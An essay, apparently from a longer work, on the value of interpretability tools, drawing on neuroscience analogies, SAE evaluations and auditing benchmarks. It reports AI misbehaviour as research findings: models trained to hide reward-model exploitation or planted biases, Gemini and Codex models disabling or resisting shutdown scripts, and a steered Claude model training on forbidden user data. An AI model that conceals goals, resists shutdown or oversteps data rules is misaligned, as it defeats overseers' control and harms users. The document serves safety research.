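In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik (2002) followed his high school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, a subject with about 10,000 new papers a year, and worried that biologists understood the process less as they collected more facts. He imagined them trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway has molecules.

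His biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. They remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see which radios stop playing. Somebody finds that the music depends on a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. A graduate student then finds that some radios need a graphite object instead. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio uses. Both objects are aerials, which an engineer would probably have recognised immediately.

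The imaginary biologists' findings are mostly true, and their catalogue of parts would let them replace a component that had visibly burned out. It wouldn't help if several adjustable components were set wrong, because they would look normal and be connected normally. Lazebnik blamed biology's lack of a precise, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. He also argued that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one, and later tests of this type rely on that argument. Because this was a thought experiment, though, Lazebnik decided what the biologists would miss.

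### A chip that runs three video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested analysis methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. Programmers had used this complete wiring diagram to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. As "behaviours", Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated only ten seconds of each game starting up, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play.

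Many computer science students can explain how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out. These include registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this they could recover with standard neuroscience methods.

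In the first analysis, a program sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections, which separated those that store a value from those that mostly invert a signal. This structure is real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting doesn't show that the chip carries out instructions.

For the lesion study, they forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Lesions in 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and lesions in 186 stopped just one. Each of those 186 transistors does a small job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up. The usual reasoning would label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", but the list would probably have been different with other games.

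Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses, but the five they examined closely had no direct role in setting brightness. The pattern probably arose because different stages of the game use different transistors and display different colours.

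Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction, which summarises the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of a few patterns over time. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. Those signals matter to the chip, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Somebody without that list would not have known what the patterns meant.

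Other methods gave similarly partial answers. Average activity in each region of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. While the chip was running Pitfall, however, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

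### Whether the chip was a fair test

An obvious objection to comparing a brain with a processor is that brains evolved, their neurons are noisy and work in parallel, and a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording answer that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small and predictable and they could record and change everything in it.

This answer is good except on specialisation. They concede that the parts of a large mammal's brain are far more specialised than those of the chip, whose transistors serve whatever program is running. Lesions and tuning curves reveal more about specialised parts, so both methods may work better on brains. Chalfie, for example, used laser lesions to find the worm's touch neurons.

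Another objection is that no sensible neuroscientist would use these methods without a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording partly accept this, since they describe their work as a check on the "naïve use" of the methods. They say lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known chips contain them. But they point out that somebody has to think of the right structure to look for, and that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous.

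The experiment didn't include a team that started from hypotheses, so it can't show that question-first research would have done better. But because the data were complete, it is strong evidence against a common hope of tool-first researchers, that the standard analyses will produce an explanation once there is enough data. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, suggests that biologists in that field also have a great deal of data but often no satisfying account of the mechanism.

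Jonas and Kording also judged the results themselves, already knowing how the chip works. A more informative test would have been to give the recordings to scientists who didn't know and score their conclusions. Interpretability researchers have since run tests of that kind, as well as tests on networks with nothing to find.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge an SAE by an automatic score. A language model writes a description of a feature, then gets new texts with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked words are where the feature is active. If it is usually right, the feature counts as interpretable.

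Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this score on several models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. They then scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained networks scored higher. As a control, they replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and those scores were close to chance.

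A random network scrambles its input, but a given word still produces similar activity each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on the word "papers" and easy to annotate accurately. The annotation is uninteresting, though, because the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks in how many different words each feature responded to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. So the SAEs may well have found learned concepts in the trained networks, even though the usual score couldn't show it. The paper's original title included the claim that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but the researchers later changed the title to blame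 the metrics instead.

Two earlier studies, one of single-layer models and one of models that played chess, had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare, whereas most words and the ideas they express are rare in any given text. Language is therefore already sparse before a network processes it.

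Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active ones, and the fourth found 43%. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well, accounting for 71% of the variation, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

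On a real language model, they randomised the SAE instead of the network by keeping the SAE's directions close to their random starting points. This SAE scored almost as well as a normal one on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). It did about as well on editing the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72).

These results are less damaging than they look, because the directions weren't entirely random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some other, useful direction. Two random directions in that model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE still had a lot of room to learn. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the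 share of variation that one SAE design reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, which seems right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. A researcher applies the same method to the real network and to *B* randomised copies, and counts the number *k* of copies that score at least as well as the real one. Then

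*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 99 copies matches the real network, *p* is 0.01. On the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested, the usual interpretability score would probably fail this test. Passing it would show that a result is unlikely to come from a random network, but not that the explanation is correct.

### Networks with a planted circuit

To check whether an explanation is correct, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. The program Tracr can turn a written algorithm into the weights of a transformer, but the resulting networks look very different from trained ones. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to use the same circuits.

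In training, they patch one component and adjust the weights until the output changes as the algorithm's would under the same patch. Patching a component outside the circuit should leave the output unchanged.

Researchers can then run any method for finding circuits and count its mistakes. If the planted circuit has 10 components and the method selects 12, of which 8 are correct, it has missed 2 and wrongly included 4. Jonas and Kording had no comparable way to score their methods, because they were looking for understanding rather than a list of parts.

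### Models with something to hide

Listing parts falls far short of finding out that a model has an objective its developers didn't intend. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who knew nothing about the training, to investigate the model.

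Three teams found the hidden objective, using techniques that included SAEs, prompts designed to trick the model, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it. Because the successful teams had access to both, we can't tell from this result how much the SAEs contributed. The experiment is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

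Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided that problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour (example conversations or documents describing it) and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models.

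The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The table gives the share of runs in which one of the guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside the chat format, from many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
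| User sampling: the model writes the user's messages, with many automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the tool supplies the start of the model's answers, with many automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

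The best tools didn't look inside the model. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8. Two of the tools that use automatic prompts each reached 15. The most useful tools that read or changed activations were steering vectors built from prefilled answers and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

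Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence from a tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering misled the agent by making models confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

These scores therefore depend on the user as well as the tool. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might get more out of SAEs. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because the company Goodfire had trained them on the original Llama, before anyone planted the behaviours.

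### The price of a known answer

Planted tests take little effort compared with the work they can save. AuditBench covers 13 set-ups, each with 16 runs on each of 56 models, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations, more than any human team could do.

Testing a tool early could lower its break-even point. In the earlier example, a tool that took 100 weeks to build and had a 50% chance of working broke even after 40 questions. Suppose the team can build a rough version in 20 weeks and test it on a planted case before spending the other 80. If the test catches every bad tool, the expected build time falls to 60 weeks and the break-even point to 24 questions. If it catches only half of them, the figures are 80 weeks and 32 questions.

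However, all 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often a tool would lead an investigator to wrongly report one in an unaltered model. This could happen often, given the false confessions under honesty steering. Adding some unaltered models and counting the false reports would measure it.

It is much harder to know whether a naturally trained model resembles any of the models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs can leave unusually clear traces, so a behaviour that emerged gradually over normal training may be harder to find. Their results also varied greatly with how they planted the behaviour. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess,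 no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

This weakens Lazebnik's argument, because here a tool's failure on one system didn't predict its failure on another of about the same complexity. Planted tests are still good proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly. But a tool that fails on one type of planted model is worth trying on the others before abandoning it. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types of model because nobody knows which type future AI systems will resemble.

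## How neural networks differ from brains as objects of study

A neural network is a file, so researchers can copy it, alter it and run it as often as they like, which they cannot do with a mouse's brain. This let them plant hidden behaviours in 56 copies of one model. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed advantages of this kind in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He wrote that neuroscientists have only started to understand the brain after decades of work, so anyone who hopes to make faster progress on artificial networks should exploit the differences "as ruthlessly as possible".

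| Task | In a living brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity | Some of the neurons, with noise, for a limited number of stimuli | Every neuron, without noise, for millions of inputs |
| Map connections | Years of slicing and tracing, and then only estimates of strength and sign | Exact weights, already in the file |
| Intervene | Drugs, lesions or light | Set any neuron to any value, or edit a single weight |
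| Repeat | Different neurons in every animal, and they change and die | The same neurons every time, in any laboratory |

Three of the BRAIN Initiative's seven priorities were to map connections, record activity and switch neurons on or off. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can do all three on the first day. Researchers don't have to store the recordings, because they can recompute any part of them from the weights. Recording four million neurons over a billion tokens, at one byte per value, would produce four petabytes, more than a quarter of what BRAIN's archives hold.

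Researchers can also rerun a network's training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a researcher discovered "grokking" by leaving a training run going while on holiday. The model had seemed only to memorise its examples, then abruptly began to solve new ones, a change that usually comes with simpler internal workings. Other researchers could repeat the run and study the change as it happened, but nobody can repeat a brain's development. Rerunning training is practical only for small models, because large ones cost too much to retrain out of curiosity.

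These differences weaken the case for tools that only measure. In the break-even calculation, a tool is worth building if it saves enough time over a slower method, and there is little time to save when the slower method takes an afternoon. The remaining difficulty is interpreting the measurements, which is closest to BRAIN's priority of developing theory and data analysis. Measurement is only this easy with access to the weights. Companies keep the weights of many of their best models private, so outsiders may have less access to the inside of such a model than a neuroscientist with a probe has to a brain.

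Olah listed two more advantages that help less with language models. First, the vision networks he studied apply the same weights at every position in an image, so understanding one neuron means understanding all its copies. Second, there are fewer neurons to study. By his count, early vision takes about 150 million neurons in one area of the human brain and about 1,000 in the network InceptionV1. Language models also reuse weights across tokens, but Lindsey and colleagues still needed 30 million features for one of Anthropic's smaller models, too many to study one by one.

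Researchers who study neural networks can also separate causes from coincidences. They start with an image of random noise and adjust it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron detects heads, and if only an ear appears, it probably responds mostly to ears. This is harder with text, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

### Full access without understanding

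Neuroscientists have noticed that complete data might not be enough for understanding. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) pointed out that researchers know an artificial network's connections, the activity of every neuron, its learning rule and all its training data, but still have to decide what it would mean to understand the network.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks that show how large the gap is. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it worked on seriously has 432 weights, and ARC failed to understand it.

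ARC has a precise idea of an explanation. It is a way to estimate how often the model is right by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples and counting the successes. ARC judges such an estimate in two ways:

- Accuracy for the effort: with the same amount of computation, does the estimate come as close to the truth as testing the model on random examples?
- Surprise accounting: how many coincidences does the explanation have to check or leave unexplained, measured in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly calling a coin toss? ARC claims full understanding if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the model.

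The smallest example has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input. ARC showed that the possible inputs divide into six regions. In each region, the model multiplies the two numbers by fixed amounts and compares the results. The answer is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the multipliers match to about one part in 2,000, so the model is wrong only when the two numbers are nearly equal. This analysis predicts one error in about 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, checking the four regions took 4, and the two near-matches took 22. ARC thinks training plausibly needed the same total, 40 bits.

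The 432-weight model picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. They track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. This is useful because the second-largest number is the largest one left after the maximum is removed. ARC used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to anything in the handmade network, so it still can't explain why the trained model is 95.3% accurate.

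ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate that score from the weights as efficiently as random testing does, and says success on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough. Random testing is hard to beat because a run on 10,000 random lists would typically give the score to within about 0.2 percentage points.

This standard is much stricter than most safety questions need. Someone who wants to know whether a model is concealing an objective doesn't have to predict the model's accuracy to a fraction of a point. AlgZoo is therefore strong evidence against expecting to fully understand large models soon, but much weaker evidence against partial explanations like the one for the Dallas prompt. It also gives tool-builders a specification that clearly shows when a method has failed, which many of them lack.

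ARC worries mainly about rare behaviour that random testing would miss. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, from the trading firm Jane Street, describes an artificial example, a puzzle network that outputs 0 for almost every input. Testing it reveals very little, so solvers had to work from the weights. When the firm published the puzzle, it wasn't sure that anyone could solve it.

### Shared neurons and spare parts

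Researchers have access to every neuron in a neural network, but neurons are not the right units to study, because most of them respond to several things. Many neurons in brains do too, but biologists can sort those by their genes, shape and position, and the fly models relied on such information. The neurons in one layer of a network all follow the same formula and have no such types. Researchers have to construct their own units, for example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it is difficult to check whether those units are features of the network or products of the tool. The need to construct units favours tool-building, as long as the tool's makers also do these checks.

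Self-repair favours question-first research, because a network has too many combinations of components to test them all. When a researcher ablates one component, others can compensate immediately and hide its importance, whereas the animals in Otchy's experiments took days to recover from a lesion. To find these backup components, a researcher has to ablate components in combination. If a network has 1,000 components and each test takes a second, testing them one at a time takes 17 minutes, testing every pair takes nearly six days, and testing every set of three takes more than five years.

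The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports that, in the worst case, the number of ablations needed for a complete account of a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* have more possible subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real networks may be much easier than the worst case, but testing every subset and then looking for patterns is not an option. A researcher investigating one behaviour, with a guess about which parts produce it, needs to try only a few combinations.

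The same article warns about "localization illusions", in which an intervention leads researchers to wrongly attribute a function to one part of a network. Researchers therefore still need to interpret interventions carefully, even when they can make any intervention they want.

### Where the design is written

In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Adam Marblestone why a perfect map of the brain would help, given that researchers can see every weight in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone's organisation, Convergent Research, supports brain-mapping projects. He replied that we do have a description of the language model, consisting of its architecture, learning rule, starting state and training data. Patel objected that engineers know these things because they built the model, and that a connectome is more like the weights.

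Patel's objection is correct, but it also shows why maps are more useful to neuroscientists. Nobody has the code for a brain, so neuroscientists have to infer its architecture and learning rules from tissue. Marblestone thinks a connectome would narrow the possibilities, for instance by showing how many kinds of training signal there are. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he notes that the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This suggests that evolution gave the fly many separate training signals. In an artificial network, the developers' code specifies the training signal.

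A complete map of a brain could reveal its design, but engineers already know a neural network's design, and only what training produced remains to be found. Marblestone is least hopeful about understanding that part. He cites *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), by Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, for the argument that a network trained to predict something very complicated will perform very complicated computations. On this view, we may never fully capture those computations, but we can still say how the network came to perform them. Marblestone wants to know how the cortex learns, and says he doesn't need to know how it computes "Golden Gate Bridge".

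That is a reasonable aim for neuroscience but not enough for AI safety, where the worrying behaviour is usually learned. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Knowing everything about the machine wouldn't reveal whether the program has a back door. Of two models with the same architecture and slightly different training data, one could have a back door and the other not. If Marblestone is right that nobody can describe everything a network has learned, researchers need a question to help them choose which parts matter.

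### Tools that expire

Neuroscientists can use a good probe for decades, but a tool fitted to one AI model loses much of its value when the company replaces the model. By the break-even calculation, a tool is worth building when *p × n × s* (its chance of working, the number of questions it serves and the time it saves on each) is greater than *C*, the time it takes to build. A tool that takes 20 weeks to build for each model and serves five questions before the next model arrives has to save four weeks per question to break even if it is certain to work, and eight if it has a 50% chance of working. Those are large savings to expect when a probe or a well-chosen set of prompts might answer the question in days.

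This is worse because models are soon replaced. If one person spends 20 weeks building a tool for a model that is current for 26 weeks, six weeks remain to use it.

A tool that carries over to new models doesn't have to save as much time per question. Suppose the first version takes 20 weeks and refitting it to each of the next four models takes four. The total is 36 weeks for 25 questions, so at the same 50% chance the tool has to save just under three weeks per question to break even. Builders should therefore work out in advance which parts will still work on a new model. An SAE has to be retrained for each model, though the training recipe carries over. In AuditBench, even altering a model put SAEs trained on the original at a disadvantage.

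An old neural network can still be useful to study. Olah and his collaborators were still studying InceptionV1, a 2014 model, seven years later, because they understood thousands of its neurons fairly well and could build on that work. They used it much as biologists use the fruit fly. Studying an old model works for questions about how networks compute in general, but not for finding out whether a company's newest model is safe.

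Tools for networks are also easy to share. Laboratories have to buy Neuropixels probes, but they can download an SAE as a file. If five teams with five questions each share the 20-week tool, it has to save only 1.6 weeks per question to break even. The teams must be studying the same model, though, and only people inside the company can use a tool for its private model.

### When AI agents do the investigating

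AuditBench showed, in more than 11,000 runs, that AI agents can already carry out simple investigations. Agents can ask many more questions than people, but they also answer each one faster without a tool, so a tool saves them less time per question. If they ask ten times as many questions and the tool saves a tenth as much time on each, it saves the same total time. Building the tool then becomes more worthwhile only if agents can also build it faster, or if it makes new questions answerable.

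So far, AI agents seem most useful where success is easy to measure. In a fellowship programme at Anthropic in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as flattery and deception. The best methods reduced the faults significantly and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could optimise against public benchmarks for these faults. This was not interpretability research, which has few comparable benchmarks.

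ARC started a contest in 2026, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to estimate a network's average output from its weights within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. ARC chose networks with random weights because good estimates for trained ones are difficult "even for tiny models". It encourages contestants to use language models, partly to see what the models can do with a well-defined target. It also warns that its program for counting these operations is "definitely hackable". Agents that run thousands of attempts are likely to find such loopholes, so tests with known answers will become more valuable as agents do more of the work.

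### Working to a deadline

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that figuring out how models operate seems "a task of overriding importance". Importance alone doesn't favour tool-first or question-first research, but a deadline might. Researchers on the genome project could plan for 15 years, and the brain-tumour drug vorasidenib was still worth having 16 years after researchers found its target by sequencing. Safety researchers want answers before AI systems become much more powerful, and they don't know when that will be.

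Marblestone applied this argument to his own field. He told Patel that connectome research is "not super practical and relevant" in an "AI 2027 scenario", where AI transforms the world within a few years. His own guess was closer to ten years, which he thinks could be long enough for connectomes to matter. The value of connectome research thus depends heavily on how soon AI transforms the world, which nobody can know in advance.

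The deadline affects interpretability tools less, because building them usually takes months. It also gives researchers a reason to work on methods, since an explanation of today's model may not hold for a later, more dangerous one. It counts most against tools that help only once they are complete, such as a method for fully understanding a model. ARC has progressed from 10 weights to 32, far short of the billions in large models. ARC replies that its methods could be useful sooner, for example in estimating the chance of a very rare behaviour, where partial success would still help.

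### Levels of analysis

Marr's three levels apply easily to neural networks because they concern what a system does and how, whatever it is made of. Zhonghao He and colleagues argue in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) for studying networks at several levels, using a framework and methods from neuroscience. To study deception in Marr's order, for example, a researcher would first decide what counts as deceiving someone and when a model does it. The researcher would then work out what procedure the model might follow, such as keeping track of what the user believes, and only then look for the features involved.

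Mirror neuron researchers skipped the first step. That step is much easier with a network, because researchers can test the same model on thousands of variations of one situation without it remembering the others. But networks also add a difficulty that monkeys don't, since a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may recognise that it is being tested.

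## What interpretability's own tool-building has returned

Interpretability researchers have run a tool-first programme of their own. From 2023, groups at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), without aiming to explain any particular behaviour. They hoped an SAE would turn any activity inside a network into a list of readable features, which would make most later questions easier to answer.

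Anthropic trained SAEs on a very small transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and on one of its commercial models in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). An OpenAI group led by Leo Gao then trained SAEs on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so that researchers elsewhere could skip the expensive training. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues used a tool related to the SAE to build their attribution graphs.

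| Work | Network | Features |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | One layer with 512 MLP neurons | 4,096 in the SAE the researchers studied most closely |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million |
| Gao's group at OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2, mainly the models with 2 and 9 billion weights | More than 30 million across the set |
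| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million |

Even the large SAEs left a lot out. When Gao's group replaced some of GPT-4's activity with the SAE's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

### What SAEs found, and where simpler methods did as well

Some of the findings surprised the people who made them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. They expected to show that the model chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before that line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

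The features for people and things that a model knows about were another surprise. Steering with them can make the model say "I don't know", which would normally be weak evidence because many steering vectors can do that. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives this result more weight because the search that found these features made no reference to declining questions.

SAEs also helped researchers find the goal that Marks and his colleagues had planted in a model. But Google DeepMind's team points out that these researchers had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

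SAEs did worse when researchers already knew what they were looking for. A Google DeepMind team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also worked poorly for making a model forget particular knowledge. A classifier for personal information was a partial exception, though the SAE version did worse than the alternative on English-only data.

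AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods for steering models and detecting concepts in them, and simple baselines beat SAEs at both. A later paper responding to AxBench, which *Methodological disaster zone* cites alongside it, reported that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. How well SAEs steer may therefore depend a lot on how researchers choose and use the features.

Google DeepMind's team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that building a dataset works better when the target is already known. ENCODE was useful in a similar way, because data of the kind it collects gave researchers a short list of places to look for the DNA switch that controls BCL11A.

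### Google DeepMind's reassessment

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, is unusually frank about the team's own mistakes. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, comparing designs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity for a given number of active features. The scores improved, and SAEs kept working on larger models. But the team had adopted SAEs in the hope of making any activity readable, and it felt it had learned little about whether they could do this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It didn't know how much reconstruction error was acceptable, or what a given error implied about an SAE's abilities.

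This is a problem for the idea that tool-building goes well when engineers have a number to improve. Engineers had such a number for both GCaMP6 and SAEs, but neuroscientists could say in advance what they would see with a more sensitive indicator, while nobody could say what they would learn from an SAE with 10% less error.

The team's remedy was to measure progress with proxy tasks, each of which stands in for an eventual goal that the team calls a "North Star". If the goal is to find hidden objectives in powerful future systems, for example, the proxy task might be a test like the one Marks and his colleagues ran. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the real goal. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave two reasons for using proxy tasks. Researchers can easily fool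 themselves without an objective test, and a true insight may still not be useful.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss real strategic deception. The team therefore wants researchers to keep checking whether the proxy still measures progress toward the goal.

It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing or steering. Its example is an investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's reasoning and saw that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always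 complied, so they did not need to look inside it. In later tests by Palisade Research, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not cover every model.

The team called this one bet among several and proposed judging it by what it achieves on tasks. It did not say that others should stop trying to understand networks fully. Google DeepMind also kept making tools, and the same month it released Gemma Scope 2, a larger set for the Gemma 3 models. Making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly eight times what the BRAIN Initiative's archives hold.

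The release and the reassessment can be reconciled, because a tool that isn't worth building for one team's use can still be worth building for hundreds of outside researchers.

### What the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used

The reassessment's main example is an audit in which one steering vector, without an SAE, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. The simple vector worked best despite the effort the field had put into SAEs. Google DeepMind's team says that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make this sort of steering easier.

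The full audit shows a larger role for SAEs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its report on the model's testing, researchers used SAE features to see what had changed during training. One feature, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", had become much more active on prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. *Tim Hua's Shortform* likewise describes the steering as using both SAE features and contrasting prompts.

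Suppressing that feature changed what the model did. In one test scenario, the model had to improve a content filter and had access to 4.1 million samples of real user data marked "do not use". It normally left them out and explained why, but with the feature suppressed, it trained on them and wrote that it was violating the policy. So the SAE helped the researchers notice a change they could then test, but a simple vector was enough to show the change's effect on the overall rate of misbehaviour.

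The jump from 0% to 8% is less alarming than it looks. The model didn't misbehave more than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of the experiments. When the researchers drew 1,000 samples from an earlier version of the model without steering, the features only weakly predicted which ones were misaligned. Anthropic also notes that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the effect, because recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

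### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao replied to the reassessment within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time instead of using a debugger, which would quickly show which assumptions were wrong. He also argued that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters if future AI systems are very different from today's.

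He doesn't accept that full understanding lacks measures of progress, and he describes two:

- Feature quality: researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation alone to predict its activity, and put the predictions in place of the real values. If the explanation is good, the model should still work.
- Circuit faithfulness: the behaviour should survive when researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit.

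Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers use weaker versions and make them stricter as methods improve. Gao thinks this creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

As evidence of progress, he compares his group's current results with the 2022 circuit he had described. That circuit explains how a small model works out who receives something in sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Its attention heads have 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total. His group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group also uses a stricter test, which replaces everything else in the model with averages over general text rather than over sentences of the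 same type.

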